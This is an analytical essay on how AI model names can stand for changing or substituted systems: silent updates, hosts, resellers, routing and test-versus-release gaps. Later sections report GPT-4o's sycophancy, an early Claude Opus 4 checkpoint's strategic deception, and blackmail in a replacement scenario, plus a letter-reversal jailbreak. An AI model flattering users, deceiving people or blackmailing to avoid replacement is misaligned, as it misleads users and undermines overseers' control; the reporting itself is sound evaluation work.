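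Within a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a modified prompt, and the old weights again. During the rollout and rollback, two people using ChatGPT at the same time could have reached different versions. A complaint about "GPT-4o in late April" therefore doesn't identify which version the person used.

OpenAI gave two accounts of the cause. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The longer account, dated May 2, describes several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

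OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released it. The company did not know how serious the problem was, so it could not have warned the public about the most important change.

OpenAI published a release note for the update on April 25 that mentioned better handling of memory, stronger problem-solving and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the same day that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", as Neowin (2025) reported. Ristea and Mavroudis are therefore not quite right to call the update unannounced, though OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced it and had said too little in its notes.

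The update still counts as silent under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because the public had a date for it but no version. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch a year earlier, all under the same name. None of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

Neowin also reported that developers could not yet use the new version through the API. A researcher who used the API to try to reproduce the behavior ChatGPT users complained about might have concluded that the users were exaggerating.

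OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, but it lapsed again within weeks. On June 6, 2025, it wrote that it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot it had deployed less than a week earlier, because monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. The release notes have no earlier entry for that snapshot, so people who relied on them learned of the update only when OpenAI reversed it.

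### Changes around the weights

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes made after a model's release by where they occur. Changes to the model include further training and quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to cut costs. System changes affect the prompts, filters, search tools, routing, or the amount of computation the model may use. Surface changes are differences between a company's chatbot and its API, or a switch of model mid-conversation. Abraham and Bucknall point out that regulation mostly concerns the model, although many changes happen elsewhere.

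A change to a system prompt can take effect almost at once, and one person may be able to make it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt in the early hours of May 14. IT-Online quotes the company's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

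xAI had blamed another unauthorized prompt change in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In May, whoever edited the prompt got around the company's review process. xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

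At about the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the prompt change had caused this too. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the cause was the model, which might do the same thing again, or an instruction that xAI had already removed.

A system can also change in ways its published prompts don't show. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model.

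Faults in the software around a model can be hard to find, even for the model's developer. In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its coding products, including Claude Code, and says the API was unaffected. One change lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. Another contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. The third was an instruction to keep answers short.

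For Claude Opus 4.6, the dates of the changes and fixes give the following sequence.

| Period in 2026 | Default effort in Claude Code | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | None |
| March 4 to 26 | Medium | None |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium | Bug that discarded reasoning |
| April 7 to 10 | High | Bug that discarded reasoning |
| April 10 to 16 | High | None |
| April 16 to 20 | High | Instruction to keep answers short |
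| After April 20 | High | None |

Someone who complained in early April that "Opus 4.6" had become forgetful was probably describing the bug. A programmer who used the same model through the API, or who never left a session idle, would not have encountered it. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to detect.

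The three changes also differed in how openly Anthropic made them. Many users disliked the lower effort setting, but Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product, so that change was not silent. The instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7.

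OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-5.2 Thinking. On January 10, 2026, it shortened two of the model's thinking-time settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too. OpenAI first mentioned this in its release notes on February 4, when it restored the Extended setting. For those 25 days, subscribers who paid for longer thinking got less of it under the same model name and menu label. Anyone comparing models on results from that period could not have corrected for the error until OpenAI disclosed it.

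### Changed behavior and lost ability

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

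The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper had measured a change in behavior, which need not mean a loss of ability. Every number in the original test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime, and the March version looked better only because its usual answer was correct for every number in the original test.

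The programming result had a similar weakness. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which a person would leave out when copying it. The test submitted each answer exactly as the model had written it, so the marks were enough to make a program fail. The change could break a customer's software that ran the model's answers automatically, but it was poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

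Chishti and colleagues describe the fall from 52% to 10% as happening "without any version change", but the study that measured it compared two snapshots that OpenAI had released under separate names, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613. Customers could keep using the older one by pinning it. The change was hidden only from people who used the alias gpt-4 and did not follow OpenAI's announcements.

### When the backend changes but the answers may not

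OpenAI's system fingerprint was a code meant to help developers notice changes to the system behind a model name. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes by sending requests in batches of 100 from one account, with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model favor its likeliest words. The codes varied widely for all six model names in the survey.

| Model name | Kind of name | Distinct codes | Share of the most common code |
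|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |

Because the requests were identical, the variation must have come from OpenAI's side, but a change in the backend doesn't necessarily change the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis analyzed only the codes and describe this variation as noise that anyone monitoring a model has to tolerate. Differences between machines seem a much more likely explanation for most of the codes than noticeable changes in behavior. If every code marked such a change, the name gpt-4.1 would have covered 223 noticeably different systems in two months.

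The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which was the one it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 codes with its own snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. This pattern suggests that a code depends partly on the model and partly on the equipment that runs it. A sudden switch to an entirely new set of codes might therefore be a sign that OpenAI had moved an alias, though a single new code would be very weak evidence of that.

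A direct test would group the answers by code and check whether answers with different codes differ more than answers with the same code. It would need varied requests, since one fixed request could easily miss a change in, say, medical advice. A repeated code would not prove that behavior stayed the same, because the code might not cover safety filters.

OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer programming interface leaves it out. Outsiders now have to look for changes in the model's answers, and some projects query endpoints every hour to do this.

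### A reformulated thyroid drug

Patients in France had a comparable experience in 2017 with Levothyrox, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. Small differences in dose can matter, and France's medicines agency had asked the manufacturer, Merck, to keep the amount of hormone in each tablet more stable over its shelf life. Merck replaced lactose, an inactive ingredient, with mannitol and citric acid. The hormone, the labeled doses and the brand name stayed the same.

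The new tablets reached pharmacies in late March. Merck and the agency had written to doctors and pharmacists, but many patients heard nothing. The leaflet listed the new ingredients but did not mention that the formula had changed. Over the following months, patients reported tiredness, headaches, dizziness, cramps and hair loss, and complaints surged in August as the press began covering the story. By the end of November, the agency had received more than 17,000 reports. The drug had over two million users.

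In October, the old formula returned to French pharmacies under the name Euthyrox. Patients who wanted the old tablets had to ask for them by that name, because the original name now referred to the new tablets.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the symptoms. In a trial with 204 healthy volunteers, Merck found that the two formulas delivered the same amount of hormone on average. Concordet and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the data and found that for more than half of the volunteers, the individual difference between the formulas was outside the range that the trial allowed for the average. But the same person can absorb different amounts from identical tablets on different days. Because each volunteer took each formula only once, the trial could not separate that variation from a difference between the formulas.

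Testers of AI models face the same problem when they compare one answer from May with one from June. They can use the same remedy and repeat the measurement on the old version to find out how much its answers vary without an update. This is easy while the old version is still available, but silent updates make it difficult to do before the change.

A large study of French health insurance records found no increase in deaths or hospital stays after the switch, though patients saw their doctors more often. That makes widespread serious harm unlikely. The study can't rule out that the new formula caused milder symptoms, or determine how many people felt ill because they had heard alarming reports. New Zealand had a similar scare over thyroxine tablets a decade earlier.

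French courts later ordered Merck to compensate more than 3,000 patients for the distress caused by poor information. The courts did not need to decide whether the new tablets had made anyone ill, because patients had been unable to connect their symptoms with a change they didn't know about.

Notices about AI models can similarly fail to reach the people affected. Companies mostly write their change logs for developers, and people who use a chatbot for personal advice are unlikely to read them. Mistral was the only company in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that included chatbot updates in its developer log.

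The French case also suggests that publicity can itself produce complaints, since reports rose sharply with the press coverage. Announcing an AI update might likewise lead users to blame it for bad answers that the old version would also have given. Nobody appears to have measured this. A provider could do so by announcing an update on one date, introducing it for randomly chosen users on another, and counting complaints from users who still had the old version.

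## One name for several systems, and one system under several names

A model's name can refer to different systems for different people at the same time. They may use different hosts, one may be in a group trying out a new version, or the provider may send their questions to different models. In Ristea and Mavroudis's notation, r(i; c) then varies with something other than the date.

Providers differ in how much they tell customers about what they serve under a model's name. Microsoft documents the extra content filter on its Azure versions of GPT-5 models, so a careful tester can allow for it. Some hosts don't say whether they have altered a model. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and serves another model is making a false claim, and its customers may never think to check.

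### Differences between hosts

Hosts don't always withdraw a model when its developer does. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days, until September 10. The Canadian company Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for another eleven months. Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice explaining the difference.

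A late retirement can be useful because it gives researchers more time to check old findings. But a host may still offer a model after its developer has stopped, so a claim such as "nobody can use Claude 3 Haiku any more" may be true only of the developer's service.

A host can also alter the weights by quantizing them. The 405 billion weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a provider might covertly substitute an altered copy to lower costs, or to send requests to a variant with spare capacity when demand is heavy. These motives don't show that any particular host has done it.

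Customers usually can't find out which precision they are getting. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI publishes it for each model. Together serves gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, the compact format in which OpenAI publicly released the model's weights, so its copy is probably close to the original. Another host, Groq, serves the same model at a precision it doesn't disclose. Groq's copy may also be close to the original, but a customer who gets worse answers from it can't rule out precision as the cause.

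Quantization may be hard to notice in ordinary use. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit copies of four models from the originals. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, although similar classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. The classifiers looked only at how the answers were written, so a quantized copy could still make more mistakes on hard problems.

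### Brand names that differ by country

The same brand name can also refer to different drugs in different countries. In the United States, Flomax is tamsulosin, a treatment for an enlarged prostate. Pharmacy Times (2006) reported that a drug called Flomax in Italy contained morniflumate, which reduces inflammation. Norpramin was an antidepressant in the United States and omeprazole, a stomach medicine, in Spain.

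The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared US brand names with those in 28 other industrialized countries, using 2003 data on products with a single active ingredient. HealthDay reported that 105 American names were similar enough to a foreign name for a patient to get the wrong ingredient. Another 18 foreign names were identical to an American one but belonged to drugs with different ingredients. These figures count risky names and don't measure how often travelers receive the wrong drug.

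Such a mix-up can lead to a wrong conclusion. *Drug brand name may not have same ingredient in another country*, a warning for patients, describes an American who ran out of Dilacor XR, a brand of the blood pressure drug diltiazem, while traveling. A Serbian pharmacist gave him Dilacor, which in Serbia is a brand of digoxin, a drug that slows the heartbeat. He kept taking it at home and, because he felt that his blood pressure medicine wasn't working, took an extra tablet each day. By the third day he had headaches, chest pain and vomiting.

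The man blamed diltiazem for failing to work when he wasn't taking any, and his response made the harm worse. A company whose Azure service blocks harmless questions could make a milder version of this mistake. It might blame GPT-5 and spend weeks rewriting its prompts when the cause was Microsoft's filter.

The comparison is imperfect because official hosts normally serve the model they advertise, with some changes around it, whereas the two Dilacors shared only a name. A drug's box also normally gives the generic name of its active ingredient, which is the same or similar in most countries, so a patient who reads the label can discover the problem. Hosted AI models have no equivalent label for customers to check.

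### Requests that another model answers

A provider can also divide the requests for one model between two systems. If it sends a randomly chosen share p to system A and the rest to system B, the probability of getting answer y to request x is

P(y | x) = p · P_A(y | x) + (1 − p) · P_B(y | x)

Cai and colleagues use this formula for a dishonest provider that secretly mixes in a cheaper model. It also fits an ordinary trial, in which a provider gives a new version to a small share of its users, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

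Many providers choose which system answers a request based on its content. In one well-documented example from a consumer product, flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users were promised a notice each time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained the arrangement to general readers on launch day and noted that Opus 4.8 was less capable.

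The low average rate of switching is a poor guide to how often it affects people who mostly ask about a restricted subject. Anthropic had set Fable to hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biology student using Fable 5 would often have received answers from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic planned to be less open about another safeguard. In the first version of Fable 5's system card, Anthropic wrote that it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". People who read the card knew the limits existed, but someone who got a poor answer about training hardware couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused it. Two days after the launch, Anthropic (2026) revised the card and said it had changed how these safeguards behaved.

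Users may blame the model even when a company has explained its routing. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July after a suspension. BridgeBench, an outside testing group, reran its tests, and paddo concludes from the results that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't confirm that the weights were unchanged, but the switch to a weaker model could have lowered the scores by itself.

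Customers usually get less information than Fable's users did. Abraham and Bucknall didn't try to measure routing because none of the providers in their sample disclosed in API responses which route a request had taken.

### Unofficial resellers

The best evidence of false claims comes from unofficial resellers. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in some countries, including China and Russia, and researchers elsewhere may find it too expensive. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models, including in places where the developer doesn't, and don't disclose where they send customers' requests.

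Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two AI conferences held in 2024. Among 92 projects whose public code called a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those services' addresses, added any new services, and repeated the search until they found no more. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

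We can't estimate how common the practice is from the 187 papers, because the search was designed to find users of these services. The first step's figure of 21 projects out of 92 is closer to a rate, but it covers only two conferences and projects with public code. These papers report results for a named model, but neither their authors nor their readers can be sure which model produced them. Checking later may be impossible, since four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

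Zhang and colleagues audited three popular services in depth between September and December 2025, labeling them A, E and H. They tested eight models at each, 24 endpoints in all, and put the same questions to the developers' official services. They also used a fingerprinting tool, which compares a system's answers to set questions with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the advertised model, but unusually loosely.

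| Advertised model | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, that a service substituted a model. A mismatch doesn't show that the operator meant to deceive, and the results for these three services don't extend to the other 14.

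The evidence is stronger for some mismatches than for others. At service A, the model sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which should work through a problem at length before answering, matched DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't do this. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was also 38.89 percentage points below the official score. These two kinds of evidence suggest that customers weren't getting the reasoning they had paid for.

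The GPT-5 result is more puzzling. The endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the same competition, which is very unlikely for a small model with about 9 billion weights. Perhaps the services used GLM-4-9B for only some requests, or perhaps the tool picked the wrong model. A separate statistical test also found that the answers from both services differed from the official ones, so something about the services was probably different, even if they weren't using GLM-4-9B.

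In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A reseller wouldn't normally save money by serving GPT-5 to someone who had paid for GPT-5 mini. Careless labeling seems more likely, or the tool may have confused two closely related models.

Service A's DeepSeek-Chat endpoint matched V3-0324, the version that DeepSeek itself served as deepseek-chat until August 2025, so the reseller may have been out of date. DeepSeek also changed the model behind that name three times between September and December. If the auditors tested a reseller and the official service a few weeks apart, they could have found a difference even if the reseller was honest.

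The largest fall in accuracy was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% at each of the three resellers. This fall is not evidence of substitution, because all three endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money.

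Less reasoning may not explain such a large drop. GPT-4, which had no separate reasoning mode, answered around 80% of similar questions correctly in 2023. The three resellers' scores were also almost identical, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or software that cut the answers short. Most of the 17 services run on the same open-source program or a derivative of it. A researcher who used any of these resellers could have reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash was dangerously bad at medicine.

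Safety results varied too. One attack tries to get past a model's safeguards by reversing the letters in a harmful request. Under this attack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who relied on a reseller would have underestimated how vulnerable the official model was.

Customers can't rely on their own tests to reveal a substitution. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that matched service H's "GPT-4o mini", with the real GPT-4o mini. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and GPT-4o mini scored 44.61%, so a customer who tried a few of them would probably not have noticed a difference. The gap was wider on the mathematics competition, 3.33% against 14.44%, but that test has only 30 questions.

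### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

A single model can also have more than one name. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

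Drug companies also sell one drug under several names. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. Much of what researchers learn about semaglutide applies to both brands, but the doses differ, so a side effect may be more common with one than with the other.

For Fable and Mythos, the main question is whether the safeguards affect the finding. Suppose they intervene on a share q of the tasks in a test. The two models should do equally well on the remaining tasks, so the difference in their overall scores is

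Mythos − Fable = q × (M − B)

Here M is Mythos's average score on the tasks where the safeguards intervene, and B is Fable's score on those tasks. If the testers let another model do these tasks, B is that model's score. If they count a blocked task as a failure, B is zero. The same version of Fable can therefore get two different scores on the same test. paddo quotes Anthropic's statement that blocked tasks scored zero on two tests of Fable 5.1, OSWorld and AutomationBench.

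Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that includes physics simulations and formal proofs. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. The 5.1-point gap is 1.8 times that, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although paddo treats the gap as clearly real.

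Anthropic has better evidence than the totals because it can see which tasks the safeguards interrupted. It attributes the gap to those tasks, which it blames on "earlier, less precise" cybersecurity safeguards. If Anthropic had improved the safeguards by release, customers may have been using a version of Fable 5.1 that would score closer to Mythos.

Safeguards can also unexpectedly lower a system's score on measures of good behavior. For version 5, Anthropic inferred that Fable would behave about as well as Mythos, but did not compare them until version 5.1. According to a passage that paddo quotes, Fable with its safeguards then measured "slightly less aligned" than Mythos alone. The models that took over flagged requests answered some that Mythos would have refused. The earlier inference was still roughly right.

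That comparison was also smaller than the main test. In its system card for version 5.1, Anthropic reports about 4,100 test sessions with Mythos, many of which gave the model real tools on an isolated computer. It studied the effect of the safeguards in about 720 scenarios that involved only conversation, so the results are weaker evidence of how Fable behaves when it operates a computer.

The table applies this reasoning to some invented findings about version 5.2.

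| Finding | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Mythos summarizes contracts accurately | Almost certainly, because Fable's safeguards should rarely intervene |
| Mythos can break into a test network | Partly. Fable's weights have the same ability, but its safeguards should block most attempts to use it |
| Fable fails to break into the network | No. The safeguards may have stopped it |
| Fable refuses a question about viruses | No. Mythos might answer it |
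| Fable gives a dangerous answer | Only if Fable's own weights produced it, and not a model that took over the request |

Results for Mythos help in judging how much damage an attacker could do after getting past Fable's safeguards, while results for Fable are a better guide to what ordinary customers will experience. Anthropic chooses between the two in much the same way and states in its card which one it tested for each section.

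The name Mythos can refer to more than one configuration. When Anthropic launched version 5, it gave cybersecurity partners a Mythos without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The announcement calls that version Mythos 5 in one place and Fable 5 with safeguards removed in another. The card for version 5.1 is also inconsistent, describing Mythos in one passage as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. A customer with access to Mythos may therefore have a more restricted system than the one Anthropic tested.

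Anthropic has also mixed up the two names. On June 11, 2026, two days after publishing the card for version 5, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who copied those results before the correction would have credited them to the wrong product.

Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product whose name mentions neither model. The product scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests fixes, and Anthropic offers it to all customers on its Enterprise plan, most of whom can't use Mythos directly. If Claude Security misses a serious flaw, the cause could be Mythos or the scanning software around it, and a customer who knows only the product's name has little chance of telling which.

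## The version tested and the version released

Testers can know exactly which system they examined and still publish results that don't apply to the one the public gets. The developer may have given them an unfinished model, or one without its usual safeguards, and then released a different version under the same name. Developers often have good reasons for this, and some of the results remain useful after release.

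### Why testers get a different version

Testing takes time, so developers usually start before training ends. Anthropic gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. If developers tested only the final version, they would have to postpone the release or shorten the tests.

Testing can also make its own results out of date. When testers find a fault and the developer trains the model further to fix it, the finding describes the earlier version. Someone has to repeat the test to find out whether the fix worked.

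Other differences are deliberate. A model with safety training will probably refuse to explain how to make a virus, so a test would measure its willingness to answer instead of its knowledge. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only version, turn off filters or let the model think for longer. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested several helpful-only checkpoints, several with safety training, and the release candidates. Some versions did better on tests about weapons of mass destruction, and others on tests of hacking or working independently.

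Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 against attacks that plant instructions in pop-ups or hidden text while the model operates a computer. It scored 71% without its extra safeguards and 89% with them.

### Upper limits on danger

Testing a more dangerous version makes sense when the aim is to rule out a danger. Let D(s) be how well configuration s can do some harmful task, and let L be the level at which the developer would start to worry. The argument is then:

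If D(tested) ≥ D(released) and D(tested) < L, then D(released) < L.

Anthropic's test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign fits this pattern. The helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run one by itself, and the fully trained model refused. The released model is therefore very unlikely to run such a campaign by itself.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. On the same kind of test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. This doesn't show that the released model would manipulate anyone, because its safety training may make it refuse. Anthropic called the result inconclusive for other reasons, mainly that the test had become too easy and used simulated people.

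The first condition, that the tested version must be at least as capable as the released one, is easy to forget. When experts tried to plan biological attacks with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, the model made scaling errors and presented guesses as figures. Anthropic noted that such weaknesses may be worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the released model could be better at science, and the test would not give a true upper limit.

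Anthropic tried to allow for such differences with Opus 4 by collecting the scores of every checkpoint into the report it used to choose safeguards. This is cautious, but the highest of several scores is usually too high. If four equally capable checkpoints take a test with a standard error of 3 points, the best score will be about 3 points above their true level on average. That error does little harm in a safety decision, but comparing the best score with another model's single score would be unfair.

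Developers also choose test settings with the worst case in mind. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings and dangerous capabilities at maximum effort. This is cautious if a model is less careful when it reasons less and more capable when it reasons more. But the two sets of results come from different configurations, and a customer uses only one at a time.

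### A customized Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 with a score earned by an altered version of one of its models. The score came from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In its launch statement, which Willison reproduces, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model with a score of 1417. That put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

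The Maverick that people could download was a different version from the one tested on LMArena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena criticized Meta for not making clear that its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had been tuned to win people's votes. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The Decoder (2025) reported that the customized model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

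LMArena then ranked the released model, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. AIChief (2025) reported that by April 11 this model ranked below three older ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The article opened by saying that "Meta's experimental AI model" had fallen behind, although the experimental version had done well.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference, since both the launch statement and the entry's name included the word "experimental". AiNews reports that a spokesperson said the company often tries out several variants. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

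The score was reasonable evidence that Meta could tune Maverick to please LMArena's voters. But Meta cited it in a sentence praising Maverick's performance for its cost, where most readers would assume it described the released model. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* acknowledged the difference between the two versions but still took the result as a sign of the growing power of open weights, which anyone can download. The score doesn't directly support that conclusion, because Meta had not released the weights that earned it and outsiders would have had to do the tuning themselves.

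### The preview of o3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests AI models on abstract visual puzzles. In December 2024 it took part in OpenAI's announcement of the reasoning model o3 and reported that the model scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. OpenAI released o3 four months later. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on the same test at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

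Chance can't explain the gap. For scores of 76% and 41% on 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.76 × 0.24/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100) ≈ 0.065

The difference of 0.35 is more than five times as large. At the medium setting, the released model returned no answer for seven puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

OpenAI confirmed that the preview and the released o3 were different models. The preview handled only text, while the released model could also work with images. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training, but did not train the released model on it directly. It had also fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products. Customers could not buy as much computing power as the preview had used. Because these differences occurred together, the scores don't show how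 much each one affected the results.

"Low" described a computing budget for the preview and a reasoning setting for the released model, so the two scores labeled "low" come from different conditions. At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more accurate, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be harder. The released model therefore has no high-setting score to compare with the preview's 88%.

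ARC Prize used separate names, "o3-preview" and "o3", and published the differences within a week of the release. A customer who remembered only that "o3 scored 88%" would still have expected too much of the released model.

### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

A tested version can also behave worse than the released one. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

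Fortune (2025) accurately reported that the advice was against deploying "an early version" of the model. Without those three words, the sentence would mean that Anthropic had released the model against its testers' advice.

Anthropic had seen similar behavior and attributed most of it to the checkpoint obeying harmful system prompts too readily. While investigating, it found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to training. In a related test, Anthropic told the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early checkpoints almost always complied, while the final model complied much less often, at the level of earlier Claude models.

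Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final Opus 4. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed that the final model behaved roughly like other released models. Those scenarios are evidence for this belief, and the drop in the medical test makes it more plausible. But they are weaker evidence than a repeat of Apollo's tests would be, because Anthropic chose the scenarios and nobody could compare the two versions on the same ones.

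Anthropic also pointed out that in most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which ordinary customers seldom do. That is a good reason to doubt that the checkpoint would deceive people as often in normal use, but it doesn't explain why the checkpoint deceived so much more than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called that increase highly concerning.

Not every alarming result came from the early checkpoint. In another test, the model learned from fictional emails that a new AI system would replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic states that its results come from the final model unless it says otherwise, so this result applies to the version of Opus 4 released to customers.

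### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic applies the same rule inconsistently in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It introduces the tests for catastrophic risks by stating that all used the final Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it explains that participants in the biology and chemistry exercises generally used an "earlier (but representative)" helpful-only version. Several automated biology scores also came from that version, while the automated tests for novel biological weapons used the final one.

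Anthropic gives no comparison to support the word "representative". It could have tested both versions on a set of questions that neither would refuse and published the scores.

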